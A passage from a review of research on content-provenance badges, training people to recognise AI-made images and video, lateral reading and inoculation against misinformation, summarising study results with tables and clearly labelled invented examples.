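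Each result for a faulty record comes from very few posts, so the effect sizes could change a lot with different material. Everyone also rated the feed without badges first, and no group rated it twice without them, so part of the before-and-after changes may come from rating the feed a second time. That can't explain the differences between people who saw an article with a normal record and those who saw it with a faulty one. C2PA funded the research, which if anything makes the unfavourable findings more persuasive.

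### The BBC's research

The most favourable figures come from the BBC's trial of Content Credentials. *Does provenance build trust?* (Monday and Strappelli, 2024) reports that 83% of respondents said they trusted the media more after seeing the credentials, and 96% found them useful. The 1,200 respondents chose to open the record and answer three multiple-choice questions, so they were probably more interested in provenance than most readers. The survey also asked them to judge their own change in trust and did not compare them with people who had seen no credentials.

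The BBC's other quantitative research found a mainly neutral effect on trust, with some signs of an increase, including among people who don't use the BBC. By contrast, Trattner and colleagues found that badges improved the credibility of images slightly more among an outlet's regular users.

The BBC tests also compared three kinds of picture. Without a record, people trusted pictures from the public most, then stock images, then the BBC's editorial pictures. With a record, they trusted all three equally. Monday and Strappelli call this an equalising effect, but equal trust is an improvement only if the three kinds are equally reliable. A stock image can be authentic and still have nothing to do with the event in the story.

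People told the BBC that they preferred a medium amount of information, but in the experiment by Trattner and colleagues, the full record produced the most trust. These findings are compatible, since people may like a short summary and still find the full record more impressive.

### Does more trust mean better judgement?

The three sets of results fit together reasonably well once the condition of the records is taken into account. An intact record on an honest picture raises trust modestly or not at all. A record that reveals a deceptive edit makes people believe the picture much less, as it should. A faulty record makes people doubt honest pictures as well. An outlet can make sure the records on its own website are intact, so badges there will mostly raise trust. In a social media feed, where files pass through many hands, faulty records would be more common and would harm more honest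 posts. Showing the public only high-confidence results would avoid much of that harm, but would also hide some real signs of tampering.

The rise in trust is less encouraging than it first appears. If badges raise trust in every outlet that uses them, whether careful or careless, they make people more trusting without helping them judge which outlets deserve it. General scepticism has the opposite effect on trust, but it doesn't improve that judgement either.

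A badge should change how confident a viewer is that a clip comes from the outlet whose logo it carries. Suppose that one in ten clips with an outlet's logo in a messaging group is counterfeit, as in the earlier example of the broadcaster, and that no counterfeit has a valid badge from the outlet. Suppose also that 0.1% of a careful outlet's own clips are misleading, compared with 5% of a careless outlet's. All these figures are invented.

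| Risk that a clip is misleading | Logo only | Logo and the outlet's valid badge |
|---|---|---|
| Careful outlet | 10.1% | 0.1% |
| Careless outlet | 14.5% | 5% |

A badge gives viewers good reason to trust both outlets' clips more, because it rules out counterfeits. But it also makes the outlet's reputation matter far more. A clip from the careless outlet is about 1.4 times as likely to mislead as one from the careful outlet when neither has a badge, and 50 times as likely when both do. Viewers who understood badges would therefore distinguish more sharply between the two outlets when clips carry badges, but the participants in the experiment by Trattner and colleagues, if anything, distinguished between them slightly less.

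Some distrusted outlets may deserve a better reputation than they have, and using badges may itself be a sign of care, since an outlet that publishes its editing history invites others to check it. But badges are a sign of care only while signing takes some effort or exposes careless work. Once cameras and publishing software sign everything automatically, viewers will learn little about an outlet's standards from a badge and will need to find out about them in some other way.

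## Training people to recognise AI-made images and video

Many AI-made images and videos carry no label or provenance badge, so viewers have to judge them unaided. A few minutes of training can help people recognise more fake images, but it often makes them reject more real ones too. There is little evidence that the skill carries over to newer generators or to video.

### What the lessons teach

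Most lessons teach people to look for typical flaws, such as a hand with six fingers, a shop sign in gibberish or a reflection that doesn't match the person in front of the mirror. They aim to direct people's attention, because people tend to judge a picture by whether it feels real and seldom inspect it methodically. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, cite earlier work in which only 2% of participants used a systematic strategy, such as zooming in, without being prompted, although such strategies improved detection.

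In other lessons, learners judge one picture after another and find out immediately whether each answer was right. This feedback could teach differences between real and AI-made pictures that are hard to put into words, and show overconfident people how often they are wrong.

Lessons can also explain how generators work. A generator learns patterns from millions of pictures without understanding how objects fit together. Someone who knows this might look for mistakes that aren't on any list of common flaws. In principle, this knowledge should stay useful for longer than a list.

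### Five lessons compared

Geissler and colleagues tested all these approaches on 1,200 Americans, of whom 1,112 remained after exclusions. One group read five short tips about faulty anatomy, an overly perfect look, objects that couldn't work, impossible shadows or reflections, and culturally or historically implausible scenes. A second group read the same tips next to example pictures. A third played a game in which they had 30 seconds to find the error in each of those pictures and earned points for success. A fourth judged ten pictures, half of them real, with feedback but no tips. A fifth read a paragraph about how AI learns to make pictures, and a control group had no lesson.

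Everyone then judged 15 pictures, ten AI-made and five real. Two weeks later, 764 people came back and judged 15 different ones.

| Lesson | Fakes recognised, straight after | Real pictures recognised, straight after | Fakes recognised, two weeks later | Real pictures recognised, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 63.5% | 81.7% |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 83.0% | 68.1% | 81.0% |
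| Illustrated tips | 74.3% | 80.0% | 68.4% | 80.2% |
| Game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 61.5% | 82.7% |
| Feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 63.6% | 84.9% |
| How AI makes pictures | 64.5% | 84.0% | 64.0% | 81.4% |

Immediately after the lesson, written tips raised detection of fakes by 7.5 percentage points and illustrated tips raised it by 13, while the other three lessons had no significant effect. Two weeks later, none of the five lessons had a significant effect. Both groups that had read tips were still between four and five points ahead of the control group, but the follow-up had only about 130 to 145 people in each group, too few to distinguish a lead of that size from chance.

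Ten rounds of feedback may simply be too few to learn from. The feedback group caught the fewest fakes but was the most confident, rating its ability at 74 out of 100, compared with 68 in the control group. (Neither difference from the control group was significant.)

Participants also said whether they would share each picture. The table shows the proportion they were willing to share, grouped by how they had judged each picture.

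| Lesson | Fakes they recognised, straight after | Fakes they recognised, two weeks later | Fakes they took for real, straight after | Real pictures they recognised, straight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 11.1% | 25.0% | 28.9% |
| Written tips | 8.9% | 10.9% | 23.3% | 30.5% |
| Illustrated tips | 6.3% | 5.3% | 22.8% | 27.3% |
| Game | 7.7% | 8.6% | 24.0% | 24.9% |
| Feedback | 9.7% | 9.9% | 24.7% | 24.8% |
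| How AI makes pictures | 8.8% | 9.5% | 24.3% | 23.1% |

The illustrated tips, the game and the explanation of AI significantly reduced people's willingness to share fakes they had recognised, when tested straight after the lesson. Combining the two tables suggests that people would have shared about 19 of every 100 fakes without a lesson and about 11 with the illustrated tips. But the effects on sharing were no longer significant after two weeks, and they didn't reappear when the researchers repeated the experiment with 600 new participants. In that repeat, the group that had learned how AI makes pictures was more willing than the control group to share recognised fakes two weeks later (11.7% against 2.7%).

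### Whether trust in real pictures survived

Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons improved detection "while maintaining trust in real images", but their data don't establish that trust was maintained. The researchers decided beforehand that a change of less than five points in either direction would not be meaningful, then checked whether each lesson's margin of error lay entirely within that range. None did. For illustrated tips, the margin ran from a gain of about one point to a loss of about nine. The study was therefore too small to rule out a meaningful loss.

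The best estimate is that illustrated tips lower accuracy by four percentage points on real pictures and raise it by 13 points on fakes. If those figures are right, someone viewing 1,000 pictures, 50 of them fake, would catch about six more fakes with the tips but wrongly reject about 40 more real pictures. The tips would reduce total mistakes only if more than about 23% of the pictures were fake.

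That calculation may make illustrated tips look worse than they are. In the repeat study, people who had read the tips recognised 83.1% of real pictures, almost the same as the control group's 83.3%. Weighting the two studies by size gives a loss of about three points.

### How detection can rise without discernment

The repeat study also shows why a lesson cannot be judged only by how well it helps people spot fakes. Its game and its illustrated tips used the same advice and example pictures, and both helped people catch many more fakes. The last two columns are calculated from the percentages.

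| Lesson, straight after | Fakes called fake | Real pictures called fake | Discernment | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 16.7% | 51.8 points | 1.45 | 0.24 |
| Illustrated tips | 81.1% | 16.9% | 64.2 points | 1.84 | 0.04 |
| Game | 77.7% | 25.2% | 52.5 points | 1.43 | −0.05 |

The game raised detection of fakes by nine points, but it also raised wrongful rejection of real pictures by 8.5 points. Players had become more likely to call any picture fake and were hardly better at telling the two apart. People who read the illustrated tips caught even more fakes than the players did, without rejecting more real pictures.

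It isn't clear why the game did worse. Players had to hunt for an error in every picture against the clock, which may have taught them that there is always one to find. Each group had fewer than 100 people, so the result may also be partly due to chance. In the main study, the game made little difference to how people judged either kind of picture.

### Lessons that spread doubt

Other studies have found that tips make people doubt real pictures as well as fake ones. Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025), in *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, showed 1,012 Americans 20 true headlines with real pictures and 20 false ones with AI-made pictures. Some participants first read general advice, such as being sceptical of anything that sounds unbelievable. Others read tips for spotting AI pictures, such as looking for odd hands and nonsensical text. Everyone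 rated their belief in each headline from 0 to 10.

| | False headlines with AI pictures | True headlines with real pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tips | 4.35 | 4.90 | 0.55 |
| General tips | 3.84 | 4.42 | 0.58 |
| Tips about AI pictures | 3.62 | 4.40 | 0.78 |

General tips lowered belief in true and false headlines almost equally, so their effect was close to general scepticism. Tips about AI pictures slightly improved discernment, but belief in true headlines still fell about two-thirds as much as belief in false ones. Participants who read the picture tips spent about two seconds longer on each headline, probably because they were inspecting the pictures more closely.

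Training on faces has had similar drawbacks. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* reports an experiment with 184 people in which a short session made people better at recognising artificial faces but worse at recognising real ones, leaving the trained group only 2.79 points more accurate overall than the control group. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Chen, Seo and colleagues in which training raised accuracy on artificial faces by nearly 20 points and lowered it on real faces by five. Those changes improve overall accuracy only if more than about a fifth of the faces are fake.

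A lesson can also remove a bias without giving people a useful skill. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, used faces so lifelike that ordinary viewers did worse than guessing, with a d′ of −0.49, where zero is chance. Those given a five-minute lesson detected 51% of the artificial faces, compared with 31% for an untrained group. But the trained group's d′ was about zero, so it must also have judged about half the real faces to be artificial. Among super-recognisers, people with an exceptional memory for faces, the lesson raised d′ from 0.02 to 0.74. It helped ordinary viewers and super-recognisers by a similar amount, but only the super-recognisers became clearly better than chance.

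Explaining what AI can do, without saying how to spot its output, seems the least promising approach. In the Canadian experiment by Tulin and colleagues, people who watched a film about making political disinformation with AI were more likely to judge both genuine and false news to be fake. Most of them said they felt scared and didn't know "what to believe anymore". A film about making art with the same tools had a slightly smaller effect, which was not significantly different from that of the disinformation film or of no film. It is therefore unclear from this experiment whether the alarming subject or simply learning about the technology made people more suspicious. The neutral paragraph that Geissler and colleagues used made people neither more suspicious nor significantly better at catching fakes.

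People already familiar with generative AI were less likely to call the news items fake, but the films affected them much as they affected everyone else.

### An exception among intelligence analysts

Training can make people less likely to mistake real pictures for AI-made ones. In 2024 Kamali and colleagues had 32 US government intelligence analysts judge 40 pictures, attend a 30-minute presentation by an expert, and then judge another 40. Half the analysts saw the two sets in the opposite order, so differences in difficulty should cancel out. Overall accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%. On real pictures it rose by 14.2 points. Since about half the pictures were real, the gain on AI-made ones must have been only about four points.

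The presentation warned analysts not to rely too much on any single cue and explained that flaws are easier to see in some scenes than others. These warnings may have stopped them from treating every oddity as proof of AI. Chen, Seo and colleagues suspected that training makes people suspicious when it includes no real pictures, but this presentation contained 50 AI-made pictures and only seven real ones.

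The result is encouraging but imprecise, with a margin of error for real pictures that runs from under one point to nearly 28. Every analyst had the training, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The analysts were also professionals with unlimited time to examine each picture, and people scrolling through a feed may respond differently.

Giving everyone half an hour with an expert would be expensive, but it could be worthwhile for people whose decisions affect many others. Kamali and colleagues describe how an AI-made picture of a badly damaged bridge in Lancaster appeared online after a minor earthquake in England in December 2025. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, delaying 32 services. Even well-trained staff might have done the same, because suspecting that the picture was fake would not have justified sending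 a train over a bridge that might collapse.

### When the flaws disappear

The main objection to teaching people to look for flaws is that developers remove them. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for 18 kinds of visible flaw in 100 artificial faces from each of five generators. Faces from StyleGAN2, published in 2020, had 13 of the 18, while faces made through ChatGPT with GPT-5 in 2025 had only five. Malformed teeth, mismatched earrings and lopsided glasses had gone, so someone trained to check for them would find nothing wrong with the newer faces. The most common remaining clue was an overly perfect, idealised look.

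Fakes from newer generators aren't always harder to spot, however. Before any training, the study's 524 participants were right about 57% of the time when the fakes came from StyleGAN2 and 78% when they came from GPT-5. The polished look of the GPT-5 faces was apparently easier to notice than small errors around an ear.

The researchers then gave some participants a general lesson covering all five generators and others a shorter lesson about the one generator whose faces they would see. Both lessons combined a video with practice questions. The table shows how accurately people judged faces shown one at a time, half of which were real.

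| Generator | General lesson: before | General lesson: after | Specific lesson: before | Specific lesson: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% | 67.6% | 58.0% | 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% | 72.0% | 65.1% | 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8% | 77.3% | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% | 81.2% | 89.4% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 93.9% |

The general lesson helped with the three older generators but not with the two newest, and it made people worse at judging faces when the fakes came from Stable Diffusion 3.5. It also made people reject more real faces with three of the five generators, including both of the newest. The specific lesson did not have this effect. But viewers rarely know which generator made a suspicious picture, so the general lesson is closer to what a public campaign could offer.

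Five months later, 342 participants took another test, and no group had become significantly less accurate. Participants did about as well on new faces as on ones they had seen before. People can evidently remember this kind of training for months, perhaps because it included practice and was longer than the tips Geissler and colleagues used. The study had no untrained group, so some of the original gain may have come from repeating the task.

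Remembering a lesson helps only while generators still make the mistakes it describes. Every test, including the one at five months, used faces from generators that the lesson had covered, so it is unknown whether the gains carry over to newer generators. The general lesson had weak results on GPT-5 faces even though it covered that generator, which gives little reason for optimism.

The other studies used older technology. Geissler and colleagues tested people on viral fakes and pictures from generators such as Midjourney and DALL-E 3, which dates from 2023. Kamali and colleagues used versions of Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion available by 2024. Gray and colleagues used artificial faces from StyleGAN3, published in 2021.

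Geissler and colleagues reply that habits such as close inspection and reasoning about context are not tied to any particular generator. They also point out that people who spread disinformation often use cheap, lower-quality tools, so old flaws may keep appearing for some time after the best generators stop producing them. The second argument is stronger, because close inspection only helps when there are flaws to find.

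Their tip about implausible scenes could remain useful however much picture quality improves, because it concerns what a picture shows. But surprising things do happen, and someone who followed the tip would probably reject the genuine photograph, mentioned earlier, of Kim Jong Un riding a roller coaster with a British diplomat.

### Training on video

The evidence for video is much weaker. Holmes, Somoray and colleagues note in *Fälschungen feststellen* that improving people's detection of deepfakes has proven difficult. In one experiment, people who received a list of detection strategies were neither more accurate nor more confident than people who didn't.

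Feedback has produced larger gains, though it may not have taught a lasting skill. In Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues' *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), 110 people judged 40 clips from each of two collections and learned after each answer whether the clip was real. They then judged the same clips again in a different order. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on one collection and from 59.5% to 68.2% on the other. People missed fewer fakes without mistaking more real clips for fakes.

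The improvement in the second round may reflect memory rather than better discernment, because participants had already been told the answer for every clip. Someone with a perfect memory would have scored 100% without learning anything about deepfakes, yet participants still got nearly a third wrong. People changed their verdict between rounds in about three in ten cases, sometimes from right to wrong, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 points. The researchers didn't test them on unfamiliar clips, and both collections of clips predate current video generators.

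Advice on what to teach also goes beyond the evidence. *Is Seeing Believing?* recommends training people to notice inconsistent lighting and skin texture, seams around the face, and speech that doesn't match the mouth. Its experiments tested whether visual and audio flaws make a video less credible, not whether learning to look for those flaws helps people judge videos better. The paper adds that a lack of visible flaws doesn't prove a video is authentic, and that viewers should also check its source and context.

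Lessons about faces would also not help people recognise many AI-made videos. Sarfraz and colleagues included clips in which AI had extended real footage beyond the original frame, and untrained viewers recognised only 49% of them as AI-made. The person in such a clip may be real even though AI generated the surroundings.

The largest trial of a lesson on recognising deepfake videos has no results in its public registration. For *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), Campante and colleagues planned to divide about 150,000 people on Süddeutsche Zeitung's mailing list into three equal groups. The first would receive an article about spotting deepfake videos, with a quiz that pointed out what to look for after each question. The second would receive a link to an unrelated article, to measure the effect of simply getting an email, and the third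 would receive nothing.

The trial ran in September and October 2025. Like the researchers' earlier experiment with AI images, it measures what readers do afterwards, in this case whether they browse the newspaper's site and subscribe. The planned outcomes don't include whether the lesson helps readers recognise fake videos or makes them reject real ones.

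## Teaching people to check sources and recognise manipulation

Advice about visual flaws goes out of date as video generators improve. Media literacy programmes can instead teach people to find out who published something and what others say about it, or to recognise the tricks that make falsehoods persuasive. Courses in checking sources have moderately improved students' skills. Lessons about manipulation and short lists of tips have had smaller effects, and researchers disagree about how much of the change is just people becoming more suspicious. People who know how to check sources often don't do it.

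### Checking one clip

Suppose a viewer comes across a 12-second clip of a dam bursting above a town. The caption names the town and says "happening now". An account called StormAlertLive posted it 40 minutes ago, and the viewer has never heard of it. (The clip, the account and the search results are invented.)

In lateral reading, the viewer leaves the page and looks for what others say. The more obvious checks are replaying the clip, reading the account's description and scrolling through its other posts, but these use only material from the person whose reliability is in doubt.

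| Search | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The account's name, in quotation marks | A fact-check of an old hurricane video that the account presented as new | The account has misled people before |
| The town's name and "dam" | Nothing from the local newspaper, the emergency services or the dam's operator | Little so far, because 40 minutes may be too soon |
| Reverse image search on three frames | The same clip, posted in 2021 with the name of a dam in another country | The caption is false |
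| The name of the other dam | News agency reports from 2021, with pictures from other angles | The clip probably shows a real event somewhere else |

The viewer can stop there, without having judged whether the water looked real.

The third search was conclusive because a video can't be newer than its first upload. Failing to find an old copy proves much less, since search engines miss many posts. People who repost clips also trim, crop or mirror them, so it helps to search for several frames. It also helps to search in the language of the place where the event supposedly happened.

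If no older copy turns up, the viewer can check the place and date. Shop signs, road markings and the shape of the hills should match street-level photographs or satellite images, and the weather should match records for that day. A mismatch is stronger evidence than a match, because a fake can also show the right place. If someone gives a video generator a real photograph of the dam as its first frame, much as DF26 did with frames from real clips, the fake will have the right hills in the background.

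Sometimes every search comes back empty. What the silence of reliable outlets means depends on how likely they were to have reported a real event by then. Call that chance m, and let p be the viewer's earlier estimate that the event is real. If these outlets never report a false event, then:

P(real, given no reports) = p(1 − m) ÷ [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)]

The table starts from p = 50% and uses invented values of m.

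| Time since the clip appeared | Chance of a report by now if the event is real | Chance that the event is real, given no reports |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10% | 47% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 29% |
| 6 hours | 95% | 5% |

After ten minutes the viewer has learned almost nothing and should conclude "I don't know yet". The sensible course is to stop searching, not share the clip, and look again later, though anyone who lives below the dam should get to safety first. In a war zone with few reporters, the chance that a real event gets reported may stay low for days, so the lack of reports may never mean much.

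### Fact-checkers, historians and students

Lateral reading comes from research on websites. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 first-year students at Stanford University judge live websites while thinking aloud. In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the profession's main body, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and had an estimated 200 to 500 members.

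Participants had up to five minutes for each site. The researchers scored participants' conclusions 0 if wrong, 1 if vague and 2 if specific and correct.

| Group | Average score, College site | Average score, Academy site |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Historians | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Students | 0.16 | 0.4 |

Every fact-checker judged the Academy's site more reliable. Historians often thought both were reliable, and most students preferred the College's. One fact-checker left the College's page after eight seconds, searched for the organisation's name and read its Wikipedia entry, which linked to newspaper and campaign-group reports. He did not return to the article for 80 seconds.

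Reading the site carefully would not have helped much. An Education Week article (2023) gives a similar example, ILSI, a research institute with links to the food industry. ILSI's website doesn't mention that Mars, the maker of M&M's, left the institute because it didn't want to be involved in "advocacy-led studies".

The study was small, and the fact-checkers had years of experience as well as a method. Leaving the page is only part of the skill. According to Stanford News (2017), some historians and students did read laterally but searched badly, for example by leaving out the quotation marks needed to search for an exact phrase. Digital Promise notes that fact-checkers also spent longer than the others looking through search results before choosing one.

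### Lessons in schools and universities

In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2021), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues trained teachers in an urban American school district, who then gave six one-hour lessons over three months in a compulsory government course. Students who had the lessons improved more at judging online sources than those in matched classes. A second 2021 study, *Lateral reading*, tested the same strategies in an online college course without live teaching.

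*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) pooled 64 controlled studies with 17,120 participants. Fourteen of the studies taught lateral reading. The rest taught older methods, such as asking who wrote a text and why, or comparing several documents. The table shows the differences between trained and untrained groups, measured in standard deviations. The last column shows the range where 95% of the effects in new studies should fall.

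| | Average effect | Expected range in new studies |
|---|---|---|
| All lessons, all outcomes | 0.42 | −0.33 to 1.17 |
| Lateral reading, all outcomes | 0.55 | −0.34 to 1.44 |
| All lessons, how people searched | 0.51 | −0.42 to 1.43 |
| All lessons, how well people judged credibility | 0.29 | −0.28 to 0.87 |

An effect of 0.55 means the average trained student does better than about 71% of untrained ones. For judging credibility, the ultimate aim of the lessons, the figure is only 61%. Students evidently find it easier to learn how to search than to draw the right conclusion from what they find.

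The ranges are wide. If effects follow a bell curve, about one in nine new results for lateral reading would be negative. Its advantage over older methods is also uncertain, because the difference was statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level the researchers had chosen.

Fendt and colleagues think it unlikely that unpublished failures have distorted their results, but one of their checks gives reason for doubt. About 51% of the effects were statistically significant, whereas they estimate from their model that only 16% would be if every result were available. One of their corrections lowers the overall effect from 0.42 to 0.36, which would still be worthwhile.

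It is also unclear how far these results apply to the general public. Only five of the studies took place outside schools and universities, and their average effect was 0.31. Nearly all the studies were in Western countries. Lateral reading can take as little as 15 minutes to teach, but longer courses did better, with each extra 100 minutes adding about 0.1 to the effect. The studies mostly concerned written sources, and their combined scores don't show whether students became too suspicious of good sources.

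Wider reviews of media literacy teaching are also favourable, with some reservations. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* pools 49 experiments with 81,155 people. Droog (2025) found that most lessons improved people's ability to detect misinformation, probably because they were designed to, but that effects on attitudes were inconsistent. There is less evidence on health lessons. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes short-term benefits in schools. It also cites a review of community programmes that found only seven suitable studies among 1,117 articles.

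### Ten tips from Facebook

A course can't reach everyone, so platforms have tried much shorter lessons. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) tested ten tips that Facebook had shown to people in 14 countries to help them spot false news. Participants in the United States and India either read the tips or read nothing, then rated the accuracy of mainstream and false headlines on a four-point scale.

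The tips lowered belief in both mainstream and false headlines, but more so for false ones. The gap in belief grew by 26.5% in a nationally representative American sample and by 17.5% in a highly educated online sample in India. These percentages are relative to a small initial gap. If untrained people rated mainstream headlines 0.60 points above false ones (an invented figure), a 26.5% increase would raise that to only 0.76. The American gain was still measurable several weeks later, but the Indian one wasn't. The tips had no effect in a separate sample from a largely rural part of northern India.

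These averages include people who skimmed or misunderstood the tips, so the effect on people who absorbed the advice was probably larger. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) uses this experiment to illustrate the problem.

A bigger gap between people's acceptance rates for true and false headlines doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, as Higham and colleagues argue. Suppose a person accepts 98% of true headlines and 60% of false ones, then becomes more suspicious of everything and accepts 89% of true headlines and 29% of false ones. Their discernment has risen from 38 points to 60, but their sensitivity (d′), which measures how well they tell the two apart, is still about 1.8. They had been accepting nearly every true headline, so a general rise in suspicion mostly affected the false ones. Some of the gain from Facebook's tips could have come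 about this way.

Later tests of tips give that worry some support. The general advice discussed in the previous section lowered belief in true and false headlines almost equally. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports that short tips made American adults more sceptical of both accurate and inaccurate cancer news.

### Inoculation

*Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes inoculation, a term borrowed from medicine, as a warning that someone may try to mislead people, combined with a refutation of the misleading argument before they encounter it in full. In one experiment, researchers warned people that some political actors mislead the public about climate change and gave them facts to rebut the claims. This partly protected them from misinformation they saw later.

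Newer versions teach people to recognise manipulation techniques instead of refuting particular claims, so one lesson can cover many falsehoods. A short video might explain how scapegoating works and show a harmless example. In the online game Bad News, which more than a million people have played, players try to win followers by spreading misinformation. They earn badges for six techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories.

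Early studies found that people rated false headlines as less reliable after playing Bad News, but a general rise in suspicion could also explain this. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed the available data on the game using signal detection theory. In all but two cases, players had become more inclined to call headlines false but no better at telling true from false. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) describe the two exceptions in *Re-examining the bad news game*. In one, the true headlines were so well known that players had rated them near the top of the scale before playing, which meant that greater suspicion mainly lowered the ratings of false ones.

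The other exception was a study of 1,002 Indian adults, whose ability to tell true headlines from false ones improved by 0.45 standard deviations. Everyone in that study saw the same set of headlines before the game and the same second set after it, so they may have improved only because the second set was easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets for half of them. Participants ranked a true headline above a false one 73% of the time before the game and 72% afterwards.

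This doesn't fully explain the original result, because participants who saw the headlines in the original order didn't improve either. The new study also had no control group, used only two true and six false headlines in each test, and was too small to detect a slight gain reliably.

### Two opposing reanalyses

Researchers who favour inoculation have replied with a larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more inclined to reject everything. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis.

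Another large analysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, came to the opposite conclusion after combining data from 30 experiments with 30,530 people. Neither inoculation nor media literacy training improved people's ability to tell true information from false, and both made people more likely to judge information false. But only 729 people in the main analysis had received inoculation on its own, so the evidence on inoculation is much weaker than the total sample size suggests.

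Simchon and colleagues' analysis of inoculation therefore deserves more weight, and a small average gain seems more likely than none. But Seabrooke and colleagues point to a Swedish classroom study in which Bad News improved discrimination by 0.06 standard deviations, which is statistically significant but too small to notice. Pooling more studies also doesn't correct for flaws in them, such as easier headlines in the second test. Both sides have a stake in the outcome. Sander van der Linden, who co-wrote the favourable analysis, also co-wrote the first evaluation of Bad News, and Higham co-wrote the first critical reanalysis.

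In *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) describe a broader reanalysis they were working on, covering labels, tips and other measures. In June 2025 they thought it was not yet clear whether such measures help people tell true news from false or just make them more sceptical.

### Manipulation in true news

Seabrooke and colleagues suggest three reasons why the game Bad News might fail to improve discernment. First, it gives players little practice in recognising true news. Second, it teaches explicit rules, but people already judge headlines fairly well by intuition, and practice with feedback might train that intuition better. Third, true news uses some of the same techniques as false news. For example, reputable newspapers have published highly polarised coverage.

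A manipulation technique is evidence that an item is false only to the extent that it is more common in false items than in true ones. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, analysed 214,646 claims from fact-checkers in 51 languages and found appeals to fear in 30% of them. Suppose that 20% of true reports also appeal to fear, since wars and epidemics are frightening. If 5% of the items a person sees are false, an item that appeals to fear has only about a 7% chance of being false.

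Guo and colleagues designed a lesson with this problem in mind. It covered 13 groups of persuasion strategies and reminded people that persuasion doesn't prove a claim false. The researchers gave each of 749 Americans this lesson, one of three other briefings or no briefing, then asked everyone to rate 20 claims on a seven-point scale. AI had written all the false claims.

| Full lesson compared with no briefing | Change in the gap between true and false claims |
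|---|---|
| All claims | +0.23 (not significant) |
| Claims on familiar topics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Claims on unfamiliar topics | +0.42 |

Belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, at 5.08 to 5.09, so the lesson did not make people cynical. The reminder may not be the reason, since the group that learned the strategies without it believed true claims just as much. The gain on unfamiliar topics is plausible, because people who know nothing about a subject have little besides the strategies to help them judge a claim. But the margin of error for that gain runs from almost nothing (0.03) to 0.80. The study also used written claims, so it does not show whether the lesson helps with a persuasive video.

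### Older people, other countries and later weeks

Most studies of inoculation were done in the United States, and most measured its effects immediately after the lesson. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a 2023 meta-analysis, covered 42 studies, of which 28 were in the United States and 35 measured effects immediately.

Trials elsewhere have had modest results. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports that a lesson about accuracy made people slightly better (0.11 standard deviations) at recognising false statements in favour of delaying climate action. It didn't change how well they judged true statements, or false ones in favour of climate action. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that 483 WhatsApp users became better at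 identifying health misinformation after watching a video that taught them to check links and notice "forwarded" labels. This advice suits WhatsApp because the original source of a message is often missing there.

A Hungarian trial, *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family*, measured belief in news four weeks after the intervention. Participants rated false political news 0.27 standard deviations less accurate than the control group did, and rated real political news the same. The evidence that they became better at telling false news from real is mixed. The improvement was statistically significant, but a Bayesian analysis of the same result favoured no effect by about four to one.

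In *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience*, Moore and Hancock report that older people resisted fake news better after taking a course. According to Fendt and colleagues, the course combined lateral reading with basic digital skills. Fendt and colleagues found no sign that age affects how much people learn, but the average age in their studies ranged only from about 10 to 45.

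The effects of training usually fade without practice. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) describes inoculation as having a half-life, because people forget the lesson but keep encountering manipulation. It also warns that inoculation may backfire among distrustful people who see the lesson as manipulation. This risk is a particular problem for governments and broadcasters that teach people whom to trust.

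### Getting people to check

Untrained people already distinguish true from false headlines fairly well when researchers ask them to. Pfänder and Altay therefore suggest that working on people's motivation may be more fruitful than teaching them to spot falsehoods. The network of 30 experiments supports this, since financial incentives helped people tell true from false without making them more suspicious.

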